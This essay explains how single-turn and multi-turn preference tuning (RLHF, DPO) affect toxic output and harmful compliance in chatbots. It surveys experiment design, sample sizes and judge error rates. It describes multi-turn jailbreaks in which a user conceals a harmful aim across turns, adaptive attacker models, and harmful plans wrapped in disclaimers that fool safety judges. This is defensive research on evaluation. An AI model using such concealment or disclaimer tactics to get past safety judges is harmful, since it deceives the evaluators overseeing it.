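# Does multi-turn preference tuning reduce toxic outputs in dialogue models more than single-turn tuning?

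## Toxic replies, preference tuning and the two kinds of training data

During pre-training, a language model learns to continue text from the web, including abusive text. Preference tuning, a late stage of chatbot training, is meant to change that behaviour. Developers collect pairs of replies to the same input, mark one reply in each pair as preferred and the other as rejected, and train the model to give more probability to replies like the preferred ones. Single-turn preference tuning uses isolated user messages as inputs, while multi-turn preference tuning uses pairs, or reward scores, that depend on earlier or later turns of a conversation.

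People talk to chatbots over multiple turns, so we might expect multi-turn tuning to make a dialogue model less toxic than single-turn tuning does. This is hard to check because researchers use both "toxic" and "multi-turn" in several senses.

### Toxic output and harmful compliance

Toxic output is insulting, hateful, threatening or obscene text. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition from research on online comments, a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Tests for toxicity usually give a model the beginning of a passage and score the text it writes next. For example, the *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a suite of benchmarks for the EU's AI Act, includes the prompt "I'm 99 percent sure it was someone being an...", and a model scores badly if it finishes the sentence with abuse.

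Harmful compliance is help with a harmful request, in whatever tone. The same suite includes a request for instructions on stealing someone's identity. A model that replies with a courteous numbered guide has complied without producing any toxic text, while one that refuses and calls the user a parasite has produced toxic text without complying. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts a reply as harmful compliance if it gives usable assistance, even if it also contains warnings and refusal phrases or breaks off halfway. COMPL-AI does not separate harmful compliance from toxicity. It runs the replies to both of its tests through one toxicity classifier, so the courteous guide to identity theft would probably get a nearly perfect score.

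Researchers have usually measured toxicity with Perspective API, an automated scoring service. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which introduced the usual completion test, used the service's toxicity score. The score comes from a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. It is calibrated so that researchers can read it as the probability that a text is toxic, and they usually count anything above 0.5 as toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe the service as the de facto standard in this research in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, its last day will be 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to use it to reproduce older results.

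Text that scores as more toxic also tends to score as less safe. Jain and colleagues compared Perspective API with Llama Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and found a correlation of 0.78 on English text. About 40% of the variation in one score is therefore unexplained by the other. Where the two diverged most, Perspective API was better at detecting slurs and open hate, while Llama Guard detected subtler unsafe content. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a larger gap. Of 210 replies that Perspective API rated extremely toxic, Llama Guard classed only 49 as unsafe, or 68 with categories matched to Perspective's. The researchers checked the results by hand and found Llama Guard's verdicts questionable, so some of that gap is probably Llama Guard's error rather than a difference between toxicity and safety.

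Toxic replies and compliance with malicious instructions may also respond differently to training, so a result about one shouldn't be substituted for a result about the other. Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* that English preference pairs lowered toxicity in 17 languages, whereas the earlier studies they cite had found that English training against malicious instructions carried over poorly to other languages.

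This matters because people usually ask about toxicity, while most multi-turn safety studies measure harmful compliance, and the wording of the studies obscures the difference. In *MTSA*, a framework for multi-turn safety training, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) describe toxicity as accumulating over a conversation, but their toxicity score is the probability that a safety classifier labels the text unsafe. Their main safety measure is attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which a judge finds that the model produced harmful content.

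### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of an input $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). Li, Yong and Bach used a dataset of 24,576 prompts, each with a non-toxic continuation as $y_w$ and a toxic one as $y_l$.

The preferred reply isn't necessarily the safer one, though. If labelers pick the more helpful of two answers to a dangerous question, they may well pick the more dangerous one. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pairs in which each reply is also labeled safe or unsafe. It reverses the preference when only the preferred reply is unsafe, and discards the pair when both replies are unsafe.

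The older way of using such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. Labelers write good answers, and the developers fine-tune the model to imitate them (about 13,000 prompts).
2. Labelers rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer (33,000 prompts).
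3. The model answers prompts that carry no human labels, the reward model gives each answer a score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO shifts the model towards answers that score well (31,000 prompts).

The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a labeler prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

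$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ to input $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training minimises the average over the dataset of

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

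where log is the natural logarithm. If the reward model puts the preferred reply 2 points ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If it puts the rejected reply 2 points ahead, the loss is 2.13.

In the third step, the language model in training is the policy, $\pi_\theta$: a rule, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, that gives each possible reply a probability. The aim is to make

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

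as large as possible. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own replies. The second is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy from before this step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the drift, and the number $\beta$ sets its price. Without the penalty the policy could wander off to strange text on which the reward model's scores mean little.

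### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the best policy for the objective above has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each reply and multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

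$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible reply. But it is the same for both replies in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model only uses the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

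averaged over all pairs. Each fraction compares the current probability of a reply with its probability before tuning. The loss falls when the preferred reply has gained more, relative to its starting point, than the rejected one.

In an invented example, a user has just insulted the chatbot, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The policy gives a calm answer ($y_w$) probability 0.20, an insult in return ($y_l$) 0.30, and all other replies together 0.50. Real replies are long strings of words with far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same. Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both fractions are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693.

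The update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$. Its strength is $\beta$ times the probability that the current policy's implicit rewards assign to the wrong ordering, or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 here. Suppose the policy stores one adjustable score for each of the three options, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and learns with a step size of 2. The update then raises the calm answer's score and lowers the insult's score by 0.5 each.

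| Reply | Before | After | Log of after/before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm answer ($y_w$) | 0.200 | 0.326 | +0.488 |
| Insult ($y_l$) | 0.300 | 0.180 | −0.512 |
| All other replies | 0.500 | 0.494 | −0.012 |

The expression inside $\sigma$ is now 0.5 × (0.488 + 0.512) = 0.5, and the loss has dropped to 0.474. The next update on this pair will be weaker, with a strength of 0.19, because the policy already ranks the two replies correctly.

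If "all other replies" in the last row of the table includes a sarcastic put-down, this pair has barely changed its probability. In a real network all replies share the same parameters, so making one insult less likely will usually make similar insults less likely too, but the loss doesn't specify by how much.

### The same loss for a prompt and for a conversation

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, write the conversation history at turn $t$ as

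$$h_t = (u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, u_t)$$

where each $u$ is a user message and each $a$ is a reply from the model. To train on a pair of replies inside a conversation, replace $x$ with $h$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(h) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid h)}\right)$$

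Nothing else changes. An isolated prompt is a history of length one, and the constant (now $Z(h)$) still cancels as long as both replies follow the same history. It generally doesn't cancel when a pair consists of two whole conversations that diverged, so those comparisons need a separate derivation. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn methods, covers one adaptation of DPO to multi-turn agent tasks.

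### Four things "multi-turn" can mean

Putting the history into the pairs is only one of the changes that go under the name. A developer can make any of these four:

- The reward model reads the history, so that it computes $r(h,y)$ and not $r(x,y)$. The reply "Yes, do exactly that" is harmless after a question about watering tomatoes and alarming after a plan to hurt a neighbour. A reward model that reads only the reply has no way to tell the two cases apart.
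- The preference pairs contain the history, but training only touches the last reply. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, point out that DPO's inventors handled a multi-turn dataset this way, and they still class the approach as single-turn, because it treats everything before the last reply as one long prompt. Other researchers would call the same data multi-turn.
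- Earlier turns get trained as well as the last one. *MUSE* (2025) takes DPO pairs from the intermediate turns at which a conversation became risky, in addition to the turn at which an attack succeeded.
- The reward for a reply depends on later turns. Gao and colleagues have the model write two alternative replies at some point in a conversation, play both versions out to the end, and use the difference between the final rewards as the training signal for that one turn. A bland reply can then lose to another bland reply because of where it led. Guo and colleagues apply the same idea to safety.

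Methods often combine these changes. Gao and colleagues' method uses a reward that covers the whole conversation, trains on replies at every turn and looks ahead to the end, so we can't tell which of these produced a gain from the full method. *MUSE* changes the contexts and the turns, but its loss has no term for what happens later in the conversation.

Multi-turn pairs also don't have to be about safety. *TurnWise* (2026) added multi-turn conversations to the preference data of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, with a stronger model writing the preferred replies and a weaker model writing the rejected ones. Training on these pairs rewards general quality, so it could lower toxicity only to the extent that the weaker model's replies happen to be more toxic. Some of the encouraging results for multi-turn tuning come from tasks even less related to safety. The survey's example is a 7-billion-parameter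 model that went from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

### Why safety on isolated prompts may not carry over

The case for any of these changes rests on a mismatch between training and use. A single-turn dataset fixes its inputs in advance, and none of them include the model's own earlier replies. In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so by the fifth turn the history contains four of the model's replies. The model may have learned to answer a single rude message calmly but have had no training on a history in which it has already been sarcastic twice and the user has been sarcastic back.

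Pairs that contain histories solve only part of this problem. Gao and colleagues call the rest covariate shift. Someone else, often an older version of the model, wrote the earlier replies in the training conversations. After tuning, the model writes different replies, which lead to different user messages, and the conversation moves away from anything in the data. Gao and colleagues therefore generate new conversations with the current model in every round of training.

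It is less clear how much the mismatch matters for toxicity. It does damage only if toxic or borderline text in the input makes toxic output more likely. Jain and colleagues measured something close to this. In base models, which have had no tuning, the toxicity of a prompt and the toxicity of its continuation correlated at 0.65. In preference-tuned models the correlation was 0.49, and among highly toxic prompts alone it was 0.16. This suggests that tuning weakens the effect of toxic context without removing it. The 0.16 may partly reflect the narrower range of toxicity among those prompts, which tends to shrink a correlation. The prompts were also passages from the web, not the model's own earlier replies, so the results apply to conversation only by analogy.

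The worry is more direct for harmful compliance, because a model can refuse a request outright and then give the same help when the conversation reaches it gradually. Li and colleagues prove in *TRACE* that a low loss on isolated prompts cannot by itself guarantee low risk across a conversation. Single-turn training may still help, because the same parameters produce the replies to an isolated prompt $x$ and to a conversation history $h$, and Li and colleagues themselves train only on single-turn pairs.

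## How to compare the two fairly and score the result

Single-turn training may also make later turns safer, so a fair test must check whether multi-turn tuning makes a model safer than the same effort spent on isolated prompts would. An improvement after multi-turn tuning isn't enough to show this. Most published experiments can't be used to determine it, because of both what they compare and how they count failures.

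### Before and after one treatment

The simplest design is to test a model, tune it and test it again. In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) built about 11,200 preference pairs from conversations in which the user conceals a harmful aim, and tuned three Llama 3.1 models on those pairs with DPO. The attack success rate (ASR) on similar conversations fell to around 1%.

This is good evidence that the pairs worked on that kind of conversation, but no evidence that the histories mattered, because no model was trained on the same requests and safe replies without the histories. The test was also close to the training data. Its conversations reused scenarios the models were trained on, because Jiang and colleagues took 20 pairs from every combination of 40 scenarios and 14 categories of harm.

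Jiang and colleagues tuned one model on a mixture of the multi-turn pairs and about 11,500 pairs from a general human-preference dataset. It had a much higher attack success rate (ASR) than the same model tuned on the multi-turn pairs alone. But the mixture had twice as many pairs, and the added pairs covered other topics and relied on human raters' choices, whereas the multi-turn pairs used safe replies from a 405-billion-parameter model. Jiang and colleagues attribute the higher ASR to inconsistent ratings and a conflict between the aims of the two datasets. That's plausible, but the experiment can't separate those causes from the other differences.

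Measuring the effect of tuning also requires correct scores for the untuned model. In *TRACE*, Li and colleagues report the same scores, to two decimal places, for the untuned Qwen-3.5-27B and the untuned Llama-3.1-8B on each of the seven multi-turn attacks. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the effect of tuning is unknown for at least one of the two models.

### One method against another

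The *MUSE* experiments compared ordinary DPO with MUSE-D, which also trains on intermediate turns that an automated search rated as risky, and MUSE-D did somewhat better. The choice of turns may be the reason, but drawing pairs from more turns usually also produces more pairs, more trained text and a wider spread of topics, which could also explain the result. Methods that add rounds of new conversations, such as Gao and colleagues', can have the same problem, because a one-round baseline isn't trained on that data.

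It also matters which model writes the safe replies. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B, while in MUSE-D the model rewrites its own unsafe reply. A small model may improve just from imitating a much larger model's refusals, so comparing results across the two papers would partly measure the effect of where the safe replies came from.

Li and colleagues held more constant. They trained every method on the same 400 single-turn pairs for the same number of passes, so the methods differed mainly in their loss and training settings. However, they tuned TRACE's settings on Llama-3.1-8B using the same benchmarks on which they report results, and ran three of the seven baselines at their default settings. I expect this to inflate TRACE's results somewhat on that model and less on the other four, where they mostly reused the settings. They trained no method on conversations, so the experiment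 can compare losses but not single-turn with multi-turn data.

### Adding conversations to an existing mixture

*TurnWise* comes closest to a controlled experiment on the data itself, but it measures chat quality, not toxicity. Its test takes prompts from AlpacaEval, a general chat benchmark, and adds up to seven related requests and their replies before each one. Each prompt makes sense on its own, so a model can answer it either alone or at the end of the conversation. GPT-4.1 picks the better of two answers, and the score is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins.

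The researchers ran two such comparisons. One compared the model's answer in conversation with GPT-4's answer to the isolated prompt. The other compared it with the model's own answer to the isolated prompt, where a score below 50% means the conversation made the model worse.

They started from one checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B and ran DPO on its usual preference data, either unchanged or with 10,000 or 20,000 synthetic conversations added. They repeated the 10,000-conversation run with the added conversations cut to at most one, two or four user messages. The one-message version is a single-turn control because it adds the same number of examples from the same source, but without any earlier turns.

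| Preference data | In conversation, against GPT-4 | Isolated prompt, against GPT-4 | In conversation, against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual data only | 37.4 | 42.8 | 35.0 |
| + 10,000, cut to one user message | 38.6 | 50.1 | 38.9 |
| + 10,000, cut to two | 38.1 | 45.8 | 41.6 |
| + 10,000, cut to four | 39.3 | 45.0 | 42.9 |
| + 10,000, up to eight | 38.7 | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| + 20,000, up to eight | 43.4 | 44.7 | 44.2 |

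Adding 10,000 full conversations raised the score in the last column by 5.9 points. According to the paper, gains can appear even when multi-turn conversations make up less than 5% of the preference data, which matters to developers who can't rebuild a whole dataset. Scores on separate tests of knowledge and instruction-following barely changed.

However, the single-turn control gained 3.9 of those 5.9 points without any history, and 1.2 of the 1.3 points against GPT-4. Most of the benefit of the smaller addition therefore seems to come from more chat data of this kind, whatever its format. The paper concludes that extra chat data can't account for all of the improvement. The table supports this, but the remainder is only two to four points, and every figure comes from a single run.

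The last column also puts the control at a disadvantage, because it compares each model with its own answer to the isolated prompt. The control was by far the best model on isolated prompts, at 50.1%, so it had a stronger answer to beat than the other models did. The 20,000-conversation run has the best scores in conversation, but it has no single-turn counterpart, so we don't know how much of its lead comes from the amount of data.

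The table also shows how misleading a result can be without a control. If a safety study adds multi-turn pairs and reports only the total gain, most of that gain could come from the additional safety data rather than the multi-turn format.

### A matched experiment

A fair test would give every arm the same starting model, the same requests, the same preferred and rejected replies and the same loss, and vary only what comes before the request:

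- The request alone.
- The request after the conversation that leads up to it.
- A mixture, with half of the requests alone and half after their conversations.
- The request after a conversation of the same length about something irrelevant.

The irrelevant history serves as a control. If it reduces toxic outputs as much as the real history does, the model has probably just learned to behave in long contexts as it already does in short ones. The model has learned something about how conversations become toxic if only the real history helps.

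Jiang and colleagues used a placebo of this kind at test time. They put three turns of stock questions and replies before harmful requests, which changed the ASR of ten models by between −9.8 and +5.8 points. GPT-4o's ASR rose from 0.6% to 0.9%. When the conversation instead told a story that concealed the user's aim, GPT-4o's ASR was 87.6%, compared with 64.7% when the same story came in one message. Length alone therefore had little effect on these models, and the content caused most of the rise in ASR. Splitting the story over several turns raised ASR for seven of the ten models and lowered it for three.

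The same safe reply can fit both the isolated request and the end of the conversation only if the request makes sense by itself, as the last message does in *TurnWise*. Matching the replies therefore excludes messages that are harmful only because of what came before, which may be the cases where a history is most useful. A study could add these messages in a separate arm, but they have no isolated counterpart to match.

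The amount of training text is easier to equalise. DPO trains the model only on the replies, not on the history, so identical pairs give every arm the same number of trained tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The arms with histories still need more computing time. If the researchers train on every reply in a five-turn conversation, the single-turn arm needs five isolated pairs to match it.

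All arms should also get the same number of rounds. If the researchers collect fresh conversations between rounds for one arm, they should collect fresh single-turn pairs for the other. Each arm needs several runs with different random seeds, because runs on identical data can produce different models. Li and colleagues average five runs but use the same training seed for all of them, so their averages leave out much of this variation.

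### How many test items it takes

Suppose the single-turn arm has a true ASR of 20% and the multi-turn arm 15%. The usual approximation for the number of test items per arm is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. For a 5% significance level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. This gives

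$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.16 + 0.1275)}{0.05^2} \approx 900$$

Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% would take only about 200 items per arm, because the required number is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

Li and colleagues use seven multi-turn tests, of which only one has more than 900 items (2,037) and the smallest have 150. With 150 items per arm and a baseline rate of 20%, a study has 80% power only if the true rate falls to about 9%. The percentages in *MUSE* are multiples of half a point, which implies about 200 items, so the rates of 3.5% for DPO and 1.5% for MUSE-D on one model correspond to seven and three conversations.

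The formula assumes that the items are independent and that each arm gets a different set. Giving both arms the same items usually reduces the number needed. Writing hundreds of items from a few templates increases it, because a model that fails on one item will tend to fail on others from the same template.

Adding more items also doesn't help if they measure the wrong thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten prompts about political activities from a published set of "harmful" requests. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. A model that gives useful answers to such prompts gets a high ASR. A matched experiment should therefore check its harmful items by hand and include harmless ones that resemble them. Otherwise, a model that refuses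 everything will get the best score.

### Replayed and adaptive tests

In a replayed test, the researchers fix the user's messages in advance, so both arms face the same messages, anyone can repeat the test, and differences in the scores are easy to interpret. Jiang and colleagues scripted the whole conversation, including the model's side, and tested only the reply to the last message. In their two replayed tests, Li and colleagues fixed only the user's side, so the tested model's own replies became part of the conversation history.

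If the script includes the model's replies, the test misses covariate shift, because the model never has to continue from its own earlier replies. If the model writes its own replies, the next scripted user message may not fit them. For example, the user might thank the model for instructions it has just refused to give, which makes for a poor test. Who writes the scripted replies seems to matter little, at least for chat quality. The *TurnWise* scores changed by at most two points when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the earlier replies instead of GPT-4.

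In an adaptive test, another language model writes each user message after reading the tested model's last reply. This is closer to how a persistent user behaves, and it can find weaknesses that a fixed script would miss. But the two arms are no longer tested on the same conversations, and the result depends heavily on the model that plays the user. In *MUSE*, the ASR of the same Llama-3-8B model was 22.2% with a 30-billion-parameter attacker and 15.4% with a 7-billion-parameter one. That gap is wider than the one in the sample-size example.

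The number of items can also differ between models. One of Li and colleagues' adaptive tests nominally has 600 items, but some models are tested on fewer because the attacker sometimes fails to produce messages on sensitive topics. If the attacker fails more often against one arm, the two percentages cover different sets of requests.

I'd want to use both a replayed test and an adaptive one. The replayed test gives a clean comparison, and the adaptive test shows whether the difference holds up against an attacker that reacts to the model's replies and supplied none of the training data. To measure toxic output in ordinary use, a study also needs replayed conversations with users who are merely rude or upset, because attacks designed to extract dangerous instructions rarely aim to make the model insulting.

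### Which turns count

Jiang and colleagues score only the last reply, while Li and colleagues count a conversation as a failure if any reply is harmful, even when the model refuses afterwards. Li's method makes more sense for toxicity, since a polite fifth reply doesn't undo an insult in the second. It also produces higher failure rates, which rise further with longer conversations.

If a model that has not yet failed has probability $p$ of failing at each turn, the chance of at least one failure in $T$ turns is

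$$1 - (1-p)^T$$

At a 5% failure rate per turn, the any-turn ASR is 22.6% over five turns and 40.1% over ten. Li and colleagues prove that if the probability of failure is at least $p$ at every turn, the any-turn ASR over $n$ turns is at least $1-(1-p)^n$. Their tests run from about 3 turns per item to about 70. Over 70 turns, a model that fails 5% of the time at each turn would have an any-turn ASR of 97%, and one that fails 1% of the time would have 51%. A model can therefore score high on the longest test even if it rarely fails at any given turn.

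We can't convert between the share of replies that are harmful and the share of conversations that contain a harmful reply (the any-turn rate) without knowing how the harmful replies are spread across conversations. Suppose 5% of replies in a set of five-turn conversations are harmful. If every reply carries the same independent risk, about 22.6% of the conversations will contain a harmful reply. If one conversation in twenty goes wrong at every turn and the rest never do, the figure is 5%. Multi-turn tuning could plausibly change the spread, for instance by helping the model recover after a bad reply, so a study should report the rate at each turn as well as the any-turn rate.

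The same arithmetic distorts comparisons when one side gets more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two attack methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers had scored one reply per request for the lower-scoring method and the best of 392 replies for the higher-scoring one. Over 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success per reply becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. A comparison of two tuning methods can be distorted in the same way if an adaptive attacker gets more turns or restarts against one of them.

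### How often the judges are wrong

Studies usually score toxic output by running a classifier such as Perspective API on each reply alone. For harmful compliance, most studies give the request or the whole conversation to a language model with written criteria. Li and colleagues' main judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives the full conversation but no information about how the tested model was trained. It counts a reply as harmful if the reply gives specific, usable help.

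Judges make mistakes, and some make many. Jiang and colleagues compared six judges' labels with human labels on 100 replies from their own test. The human labels came from three people, who agreed on every reply.

| Judge | Agreement with humans | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 71% | 39% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, earlier prompt | 53% | 72% | 0% |
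| Small trained classifier | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama Guard | 49% | 75% | 3% |
| GPT-4o, new prompt | 94% | 6% | 6% |
| Llama 3 70B, new prompt | 96% | 6% | 0% |

The small classifier flagged none of the 100 replies and agreed with the humans on 33, so the humans must have labeled the other 67 harmful. Llama Guard missed about 50 of those. According to Jiang and colleagues, disclaimers misled the older judges. A model would give a detailed plan, then add that it was fictional and nobody should use it. Their new prompt directs the judge to look for the plan itself. They wrote it after seeing where the other judges had failed on these same 100 replies, so the 96% is a little high, but the new prompt also beat the older judges on 300 labeled replies from a separate benchmark.

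Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless replies that it flags, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

With Llama Guard's figures from the table, a true rate of 67% would give a measured rate of about 18% (0.25 × 0.67 + 0.03 × 0.33).

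A judge that made the same errors on both arms would usually still rank them correctly. But tuning may change the style of the replies, and with it the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each model's replies are harmful and the judge is 80% accurate on both models. For one model, the judge catches 76% of harmful replies and flags 16% of harmless ones. For the other, it catches 90% and flags 30%. The measured rates of harm are therefore 46% and 60%, a gap of 14 points between two equally safe models. This could easily happen here too. If single-turn tuning taught a model to add disclaimers to harmful answers, Llama Guard would probably make it look much safer than it was.

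False alarms also accumulate under the any-turn rule. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, independently at each turn, would give a perfectly safe model an ASR of 18% over ten turns.

The check in *MUSE* is larger. Three annotators labeled 500 replies with substantial agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and GPT-4o rated the same replies for safety from 1 to 10. Counting scores below 5 as unsafe matched the human labels 88.8% of the time. The researchers chose the best of six cut-offs using these same 500 replies, so accuracy on new replies may be a bit lower. The cut-offs on either side reached 84.2% and 80.2%. I'm more concerned that GPT-4o also guided the search that produced MUSE-D's training data. A model trained on that data could learn to write replies that GPT-4o in particular rates as safe, and a test scored by GPT-4o wouldn't reveal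 the problem.

Li and colleagues give no error rate for their judge, GPT-4o-mini, but they do describe a conversation it labeled inconsistently. The model refused, and the judge correctly described the refusal in its explanation but labeled the conversation a successful attack. They note that TRACE also did better on a test scored by a different classifier, which makes it less likely that one judge's quirks explain the result. They acknowledge that a few examples can't establish how often the judge is wrong.

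The remedy is to label a random sample of replies from each arm by hand, estimate the judge's error rates separately for each, and solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

This correction works well only with a decent judge. For Llama Guard in the table, the denominator is 0.22, so a two-point error in the measured ASR becomes a nine-point error in the corrected ASR.

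## What single-turn preference tuning does to toxic output

Single-turn preference tuning, which trains on isolated prompts, already greatly reduces toxic text in the narrow sense, at least when the preference pairs are about toxicity. Any gain from multi-turn tuning has to come on top of that reduction.

### Pairs aimed at toxicity

The clearest measurement comes from Li, Yong and Bach, who used DPO to tune six models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on only their 24,576 English preference pairs. They tested the models on RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 toxic prompts available in many languages, and used 17 of those languages. The models wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective API scored every one.

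| Model | At least one toxic continuation in 25, before | After | Average toxicity, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 0.121 | 0.028 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 0.122 | 0.033 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 0.139 | 0.054 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 0.142 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 0.184 | 0.063 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 0.150 | 0.062 |

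The 46.8% for mGPT is the share of 25-continuation sets that contained at least one toxic continuation, not the share of all continuations that were toxic. If each affected set contained just one, about 2% of all continuations would be toxic before tuning and 0.2% after it. Average toxicity fell by between 57% and 77%, depending on the model.

Toxicity fell most in the two smallest models. Li, Yong and Bach updated every parameter in those two, but in the four larger models they trained only small add-on modules that amounted to less than 2% of the parameters. They think this is very likely why toxicity fell less in the larger models, so we can't conclude that larger models are harder to detoxify.

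Tuning also made the text somewhat worse. mGPT's continuations became harder for a separate language model to predict (perplexity rose from 18.7 to 23.7), which usually means less fluent writing, and most of the larger models became more repetitive. A higher learning rate removed more toxicity but also reduced fluency more. BLOOM 7.1B's scores on three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks hardly changed. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) similarly reports that DPO alone on safety pairs made a model safer but degraded its text, and that fine-tuning on safe completions first largely solved the problem.

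The examples in the toxicity study also show that a continuation can score low on toxicity without being a good reply. One prompt is a death threat against gay people. Before tuning, mGPT continued the threat. After tuning, its English continuation became what reads like a press report, and in its Spanish one the president confirmed the young people's deaths. Both are milder, but neither resembles a calm answer to an abusive user. The models were continuing a passage, so the experiment is evidence about dialogue only to the extent that they behave the same way when replying.

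Still, the effect carried over to inputs well outside the training data, though it was weakest for mGPT in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Toxicity tended to fall more in languages where the model was better at matching sentences to their English translations (a correlation of 0.73). Such matching is a sign that the model represents the two sentences in similar ways. Single-turn tuning might likewise carry over to a conversation if the model represents an exchange that is becoming toxic much as it represents a toxic prompt, but translations of the same prompt are a much easier case.

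### What changed inside the model

Li, Yong and Bach also looked for the source of the improvement in mGPT. Each layer of the network contains a feed-forward block, whose output is a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \phi(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

Here $x$ is the vector that represents the text so far at that layer, $k_j$ is the pattern neuron $j$ responds to, and $\phi$ is the activation function, which turns the match between $x$ and $k_j$ into a strength. The neuron adds the vector $v_j$ to the output, which makes some words more likely to come next.

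A simple classifier trained on online comments gave the direction in mGPT's internal states that separates toxic text from the rest. Of the 100 neurons whose vectors $v_j$ were closest to that direction, 36 were active when mGPT continued toxic prompts. The model has 196,608 neurons in total. Turning down these 36, without any training, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Turning up four of them made the model finish "I want to" with obscenities.

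After DPO, the same 36 neurons responded much less to the same prompts. Lee and colleagues, whose preference data Li, Yong and Bach reused, had already found in English that a tuned model keeps the ability to write toxic text but learns to avoid activating it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) connects this research to jailbreaks, inputs that bypass a model's safety training.

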